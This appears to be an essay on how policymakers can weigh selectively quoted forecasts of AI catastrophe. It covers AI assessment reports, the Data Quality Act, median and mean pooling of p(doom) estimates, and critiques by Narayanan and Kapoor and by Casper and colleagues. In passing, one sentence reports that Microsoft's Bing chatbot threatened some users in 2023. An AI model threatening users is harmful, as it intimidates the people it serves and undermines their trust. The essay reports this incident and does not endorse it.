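Governments have begun to set up assessments of AI similar to the IPCC's. The International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, summarises the evidence for governments without recommending policies. The first edition came out in January 2025, with two updates that autumn because AI was changing too fast for a yearly report. A second edition followed in February 2026. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a scientific panel of 40 members, who must disclose conflicts of interest and produce a summary every year. Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on AI reports less often. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) covers its 2026 report, which is only the study's third.

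Journalists and officials can check a press release against a shared summary. Nobody has measured whether such summaries reduce selective use of AI forecasts. Pielke's criticism of the IPCC applies here too, because an assessment that avoids discussing policy leaves advocates to say what its findings mean for a particular bill.

### When a quality rule becomes a weapon

In December 2000 Congress passed what is now called the Data Quality Act as a few lines in a long spending bill. Jim Tozzi, an industry lobbyist and former White House budget official, helped write it. The act required federal agencies to ensure the "quality, objectivity, utility, and integrity" of the information they publish, and to let affected people ask for corrections.

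The first US national assessment of the effects of climate change had come out the same year. It relied heavily on two climate models, one British and one Canadian. In 2003 the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that opposed the Kyoto Protocol and took money from ExxonMobil, petitioned under the Act to make the government stop distributing the assessment. The group argued that the two models gave extreme results. It also cited work by Patrick Michaels, who had shown Congress only one of Hansen's three scenarios, to argue that the models matched past US temperatures no better than random numbers.

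The group then sued the White House science office. The case ended that November, after the office agreed to add a notice saying that it had not put the assessment through its quality guidelines. The guidelines didn't exist when the assessment came out, but readers of the notice could easily have thought that the assessment had failed a check.

It was reasonable to ask why the authors had relied on two models out of many. But the petition asked the government to withdraw the report, while someone who wanted a fairer picture would have asked it to add results from other models. A useful test of any complaint about data quality is whether it asks for missing information to be added or for the work to be withdrawn, since the remedy for selective use is to add what was left out.

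Companies could use the Act more easily than most people, because petitions take expert staff and time. In 2004 the *Washington Post* counted 39 petitions that could have had broad economic or regulatory effects, and industry had filed 32 of them. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that the Act gave nobody a legal right to accurate information. The ruling made lawsuits like the one over the climate assessment much harder, but agencies still have to answer petitions.

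In May 2025 President Trump signed an order called "Restoring Gold Standard Science", which requires agencies to be open about their assumptions and uncertainties. It criticises them for treating RCP8.5 as a likely future, an objection that Hausfather and Peters made five years earlier. But agency heads choose the senior officials who enforce the order, so people who serve an administration with settled views on climate policy decide which scientists have broken the rule.

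## How a decision-maker can discount a selected forecast

Institutional safeguards take years to build, but most people who receive a selected forecast have to act on it within days. Suppose a campaign group sends a minister's adviser a brief supporting a law to license the largest AI models. The brief quotes one forecast, a 30 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe. The adviser needs the figure she would have used if nobody had picked one for her, and she can estimate it without finding out whether the group is honest.

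### Six questions about one number

She can get most of the way there by asking:

1. What event, period and conditions did the forecaster define?
2. What was the full distribution behind the figure?
3. Which comparable forecasts exist?
4. How have the forecaster's earlier forecasts scored?
5. Did the group hold its aim before it took up the forecast?
6. What would the group have cited if the result had gone the other way?

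A decision-maker can first check how a forecast defines its outcome, because the definition determines which other forecasts are comparable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that people use "doom" to mean human extinction, permanent disempowerment or the collapse of civilisation, and that they have no standard method for estimating its probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that a single probability is informative only when its time horizon, evidence and assumptions about deployment are clear. Readers most easily miss whether the forecaster expected governments to act. A forecaster who puts the risk at 2 per cent because she expects a licensing law has given a reason to pass one, although her figure looks like an argument against it.

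A forecast of 30 per cent might be one person's opinion, a survey's average or the top of the survey's range. Even a survey's mean and median can be far apart, as they were in AI Impacts' 2023 survey.

The adviser should write down her rule for including comparable forecasts before she sees their values, or she will end up being selective herself. A sensible rule would usually exclude remarks by famous people. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) collects guesses that run from 0 per cent (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) through about 50 (Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano) to almost 100 (Eliezer Yudkowsky), but these people were not all answering the same question. She should also drop repeats, since ten reports that copy one estimate add no new evidence. Using an expert panel in which many people answered the same question saves her much of this work.

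The best model for checking a forecaster's record comes from railways. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2012) describes an eight-step check for an investor who had been asked to fund a new rail line, given the pseudonym "A-Train". The line's sponsors forecast 14.1 million passengers in the first year and put the chance of falling short by 15 per cent or more at 5 per cent. Flyvbjerg compared this with 61 finished rail projects, which on average had carried 59 per cent of the passengers forecast. Of those projects, 80 per cent had fallen short by 15 per cent or more. Applying the average to the A-Train gave 8.3 million passengers.

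The sponsors' forecaster listed more than 20 earlier forecasts as credentials but gave no evidence that any had been accurate. Flyvbjerg's database included two of them, whose first-year figures had been 175 and 500 per cent too high. The forecaster objected that every railway is unique. Flyvbjerg answered that although railways differ physically, their forecasts have similar errors, which is enough to compare them.

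The investor decided not to invest, so an outsider's check on an interested party's forecast can change a decision. Flyvbjerg's account ends with that refusal and doesn't name the line, so readers can't check whether 8.3 million was the better forecast. Flyvbjerg also accepts that comparable cases are harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that past cases may not include the most extreme outcomes. For an AI catastrophe, there are no finished projects, so the adviser has to compare forecasts with other forecasts. She can learn from this what informed people think, but not whether they are right.

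The last two questions concern the group. She can check dates on its founding statements, read last year's briefs, or simply ask what it would have sent her if the forecast had come out at 1 per cent. If it reports every round of the same survey, whichever way the numbers move, she can treat the quoted figure as a fair sample. Otherwise she needs the other forecasts. (When the quoted figure is a date and she can't find the rest, the correction for the earliest of many forecasts gives her a rough substitute.)

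### A law that pays above 10 per cent and one that pays above 2

The adviser finds eight comparable forecasts, including the one in the brief: 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 15 and 30 per cent. The median is 4 per cent, midway between 3 and 5. She uses all eight forecasts instead of the brief's 30 per cent alone.

Whether this matters depends on what the law costs. Suppose the catastrophe would do £10 trillion of damage and the law would halve its probability, p. The law would then prevent £5 trillion × p of damage on average. A strict version that costs £500 billion is worth having only if p is above 10 per cent, and a light version that costs £100 billion only if p is above 2 per cent.

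| Figure the adviser uses | Average benefit of the law | Strict law (£500 billion) | Light law (£100 billion) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30%, from the campaign's brief | £1,500 billion | Worth it | Worth it |
| 4%, the median of the set | £200 billion | Not worth it | Worth it |
| 0.5%, from an opposing lobby's brief | £25 billion | Not worth it | Not worth it |

Correcting the campaign's figure reverses only the decision on the strict law, and correcting the lobby's figure reverses only the decision on the light law. An adviser can therefore avoid much of the checking by first estimating the threshold probability at which a policy becomes worth adopting. If that threshold is lower than any probability proposed, the campaign's choice of forecast doesn't affect the decision.

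She can also ask how many forecasts her search would have to have missed to move the median. It would fall below 2 per cent only if she had missed at least four forecasts below 2 per cent, and rise above 10 per cent only if she had missed at least four above 10. Four missing forecasts in one direction is a lot in a set of eight, though it could happen if one side publishes much more than the other.

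### Median or mean when the disaster is rare

A weakness of the median is that it would still be 4 per cent if the highest forecast were 90 per cent instead of 30, although the warning would be far more serious.

Expected loss, the quantity in the table, is the probability of the event multiplied by the average loss if it happens. If the adviser thinks each of the eight forecasters is equally likely to have the right probability, the chance of catastrophe is the mean of the eight, which is 8.3 per cent. Using the mean instead of the median doesn't change the decision on either law. It would change the decision on an intermediate law that costs £300 billion and is worth passing only if the chance of catastrophe is above 6 per cent. That law is worth passing if the adviser uses the mean, but not the median.

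Some analysts prefer the geometric mean, which multiplies the figures and takes a root, because it suits estimates that differ by factors of ten or more. For these eight it is 4.0 per cent. *Dissolving AI Risk*, an essay that pooled many estimates, used it to estimate a chance of about 1.6 per cent of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, lower than either the simple mean or the median. One objection to the essay was that a geometric mean is the wrong way to combine probabilities across possible worlds. For example, suppose a fair coin decides whether someone faces a 1 per cent or a 49 per cent risk of death. The chance of dying is 25 per cent, but the geometric mean of the two risks is 7 per cent.

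The mean is the right summary if the forecasters are equally credible, but it is easier to manipulate than the median. If a campaign adds one more forecaster who says 90 per cent, the mean of the nine forecasts rises to 17.4 per cent and the strict law passes, while the median moves only from 4 to 5. This is a strong reason to compute both in a debate where people choose forecasts to win votes. If both fall on the same side of the threshold, the adviser can stop. If the threshold falls between them, the decision rests largely on the two highest forecasts, which supply two thirds of the mean, and her remaining time is best spent on the reasons behind those two.

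Many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid an irreversible disaster. That is a value judgement, of the kind Sarewitz wants politicians to make openly, and it belongs in the choice of how probable a disaster must be to justify acting. A cautious official can decide that the strict law is worth passing at 3 per cent and explain why. If she instead raises the probability to 30 per cent, she presents the same value judgement as evidence.

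### Are extinction probabilities too unreliable for policy?

All of this assumes that the eight figures are meaningful, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University deny in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments acting on extinction forecasts, but not to forecasts of AI's progress or to extinction forecasts made as an academic exercise. A reader can accept some steps of their argument and reject others.

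Narayanan and Kapoor begin by arguing that a state that restricts someone's freedom, for example by limiting who may release AI models openly, has to justify this to the people who lose by it. A probability alone is not a justification. Defenders of forecasting can agree and still want a probability, because an official who calls a risk "negligible" has also judged how probable it is, but in a form that nobody can compare or score. Narayanan and Kapoor make such a judgement themselves when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction.

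The next step is to check what a probability could be based on. Insurers use past accidents among similar drivers. Asteroid researchers can work out how often large impacts occur from the thousands of small ones they have seen, and they use data from nuclear tests to help estimate what size of impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of extinction from AI have neither similar past cases nor a reliable theory to work from. *Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further, claiming that analysts of the most advanced AI face unprecedented events that they may be unable to list, let alone assign probabilities to.

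*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that AI differs from other risks only in degree. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large trials to rely on either, but NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting. The essay argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have to use rough and disputed probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference is one of degree, but they think it is so large for AI extinction that estimates are not useful.

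Another reply is to build the missing theory. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* starts from an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that splits the risk into parts, and recommends stating the uncertainty as probability distributions. A critic can then see which part most affects the result. But the inputs are still opinions, and a model's findings can simply be its inputs restated, as Keepin showed for energy. Forecasters can't find much support in the published literature either. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found speculative calculations and bold claims that often lacked support.

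The remaining reason to trust a forecast is the forecaster's good record, and Narayanan and Kapoor try to show that no record could be enough. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1 per cent. Under a common scoring rule, a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts to be confident which forecaster is better, and under another rule about a trillion. If both answered the same questions, the number would fall to very roughly a hundred thousand, which is still far more than anyone makes. A forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks can therefore keep an excellent record.

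This is a strong argument about tiny risks, but it matters less to the adviser. If a forecaster reports a one-in-a-million risk as 1 per cent, both figures are still below a 2 per cent threshold. The adviser needs to tell a 3 per cent risk from a 30 per cent one. For that, the better evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view is the tournament result that people's accuracy on short-range questions had no relation to their views on long-range risk.

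Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, but a quarter of the experts gave 12 per cent or more and a quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less. The median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor advise anyone who must use such figures to prefer forecasting experts over AI experts, but later results on AI count against that advice. By 2025 the outcomes on four AI benchmarks were known, and the institute found that superforecasters had given those outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, while AI experts had given them 24.6 per cent.

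Narayanan and Kapoor also think estimates of extinction risk are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Scoring rules also raise the estimates, because a forecaster who considers a wide range of probabilities plausible scores best by reporting the mean, which the highest values pull up. They concede in a footnote that there are also reasons for underestimates, but they find these less persuasive and leave them out because they think people who want to restrict others' freedom carry the burden of proof. That rule is defensible in a court, but an estimate of risk should account for errors in both directions.

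They conclude that governments should prefer policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Aryeh Englander, commenting on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, welcomed such policies but pointed out that if nobody knows the probability, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that a policy should also hold up if the risk turns out to be high. The light law is worthwhile if the risk is above 2 per cent but not if it is zero. It therefore fails the test of helping even if the risk is negligible, although six of the eight forecasters put the risk at 2 per cent or more. Applying that test in effect means choosing a probability near zero.

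In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome but decline to put probabilities on it. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to their treating "speculative risk" as a separate, low-priority category. The critics seem right on this point, because the median outcome can be mild even if the outcomes a government most needs to insure against are far worse.

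Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about enormous stakes is harder to answer. If extinction counts as a nearly infinite loss, even a tiny probability justifies almost any policy, as in Pascal's argument for believing in God. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) suggests that before being swayed by such a calculation, people should have a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the harm, and a survey of other dangers that score as high. The adviser's lowest figure, 0.5 per cent, is far from tiny, so her case doesn't rely on a tiny probability, though the quarter of superforecasters whose estimates were close to zero would dispute that figure.

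Another commenter on the 2024 essay raised a problem that better forecasting wouldn't solve. Climate scientists can describe a world without efforts to cut emissions, because companies with no incentive to cut them won't. AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want systems that follow instructions, so nobody can say what "no safety effort" would look like. The commenter concluded that probabilities of AI extinction are useless for policy. A milder conclusion is that the adviser should look for forecasts of the difference a law would make, which are much rarer than forecasts of extinction.

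### Rejecting a forecast because of who quoted it

Once the adviser knows that the campaign picked the 30 per cent for effect, she should discount the selection by putting the figure back among the other seven forecasts, not by striking it out. The campaign's motive explains why she saw the figure, but it has no bearing on whether the forecaster reasoned well. Without the 30, the median of the remaining seven is 3 per cent and the mean falls from 8.3 to 5.2. The middling law, which is worthwhile only above 6 per cent, would then fail on both measures simply because a group she distrusts had quoted the strongest forecast for it.

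People find it hard to separate doubts about a source from flaws in its evidence. Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, had 439 students rate scientists' claims on unfamiliar subjects, such as whether a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of cancer. When the students read that a study had a flaw, such as having no control group, their ratings fell by an average of 0.63 points on a six-point scale. When they read that the scientist had a conflict of interest, such as consulting for the maker, ratings fell by 0.59, which is statistically no different. But a conflict of interest is only a reason to check the evidence for flaws.

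Doctors don't consistently discount industry-funded research. In a 2012 experiment summarised by NEJM Clinician, physicians had less confidence in drug trials funded by pharmaceutical companies and were less willing to prescribe based on them. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, a similar trial among Dutch psychiatrists, found no such effect, and *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence of a large effect among general practitioners.

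Some discount for interest is justified when the interested party made the forecast. In Flyvbjerg's database, five privately funded railways attracted 30 per cent of their forecast passengers, compared with 62 per cent for 56 public ones. Five railways is a small sample, though, and the Exxon scientists' projections show that an interested party can also employ good forecasters. The adviser should therefore look up the forecaster's own record, and use the average for that kind of forecaster only where no such record exists. If a union quotes a university's estimate, the adviser should not correct the estimate for the union's interest, but should look for the estimates the union didn't quote.

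### When a demand for evidence is a way to wait

Distrust of selected forecasts can turn into a refusal to act until better evidence arrives, which benefits whoever gains from delay. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that industries have deliberately used calls for more evidence to delay action. They quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run its campaign of denial and later broke with the company: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay".

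They also argue that waiting is a poor way to get evidence about AI, because the companies hold much of it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report explaining why. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to put dangers in writing, since the documents could be used as evidence in court.

Casper and colleagues separate two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules govern how they do it, as nutrition labels do for food. Weak evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner, because the rule will produce the evidence. Their 15 proposals include registering the most advanced models, reporting serious incidents, requiring outside risk assessments and protecting whistleblowers. They answer the complaint that such rules lead to heavier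 ones by saying this would happen only if the information the rules produced persuaded policymakers.

As part of their case, they print a doctor's testimony on tobacco from 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter from members of Congress about AI, and invite readers to guess which is which. The passages are strikingly similar, but a sentence that was a pretext in 1965 can be sound advice about something else. They also note that a well-known article in favour of evidence-based AI policy had 17 authors, five of whom had not disclosed ties to companies. Those five should have done so. But by the standard that applies to the campaign's 30 per cent, the ties are a reason to check the article's argument, and they don't refute it.

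In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that restrictions based on anticipated harm need a stronger justification than others, because there is no clear evidence that the harm will occur. They think the justification should be stronger still when the burden falls on companies that aren't directly responsible for the harm. They recall that the US government once treated encryption software as a danger, controlled its export and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption went on to make online banking possible. Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, summarises their wider view as a warning that safety laws written now would target the wrong things.

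They also doubt that restrictions would gain much time, since open models are only months behind the best closed ones. They would put the effort into resilience, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals and power grid operators find weaknesses before attackers do. Much of that would be worth doing whatever the probability of catastrophe. But resilience takes money and legislation, and *Radical Optionality* points out that delay also has risks.

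Each side also selects its precedents. Advocates of early action cite tobacco, where waiting for proof did great harm, and their opponents cite encryption, where acting early was a mistake. Neither side counts how often each kind of mistake has happened, so an official who hears only one of these histories is again seeing a selected sample.

The two sides are closer on process rules. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers as measures that people on both sides support, and complain that Congress hasn't acted on them. When a lobbyist tells the adviser that the evidence is too weak, she can also ask what finding would be enough and which rule would produce it. A lobbyist who asks for better evidence about AI accidents but opposes making companies report them probably doesn't want the evidence.
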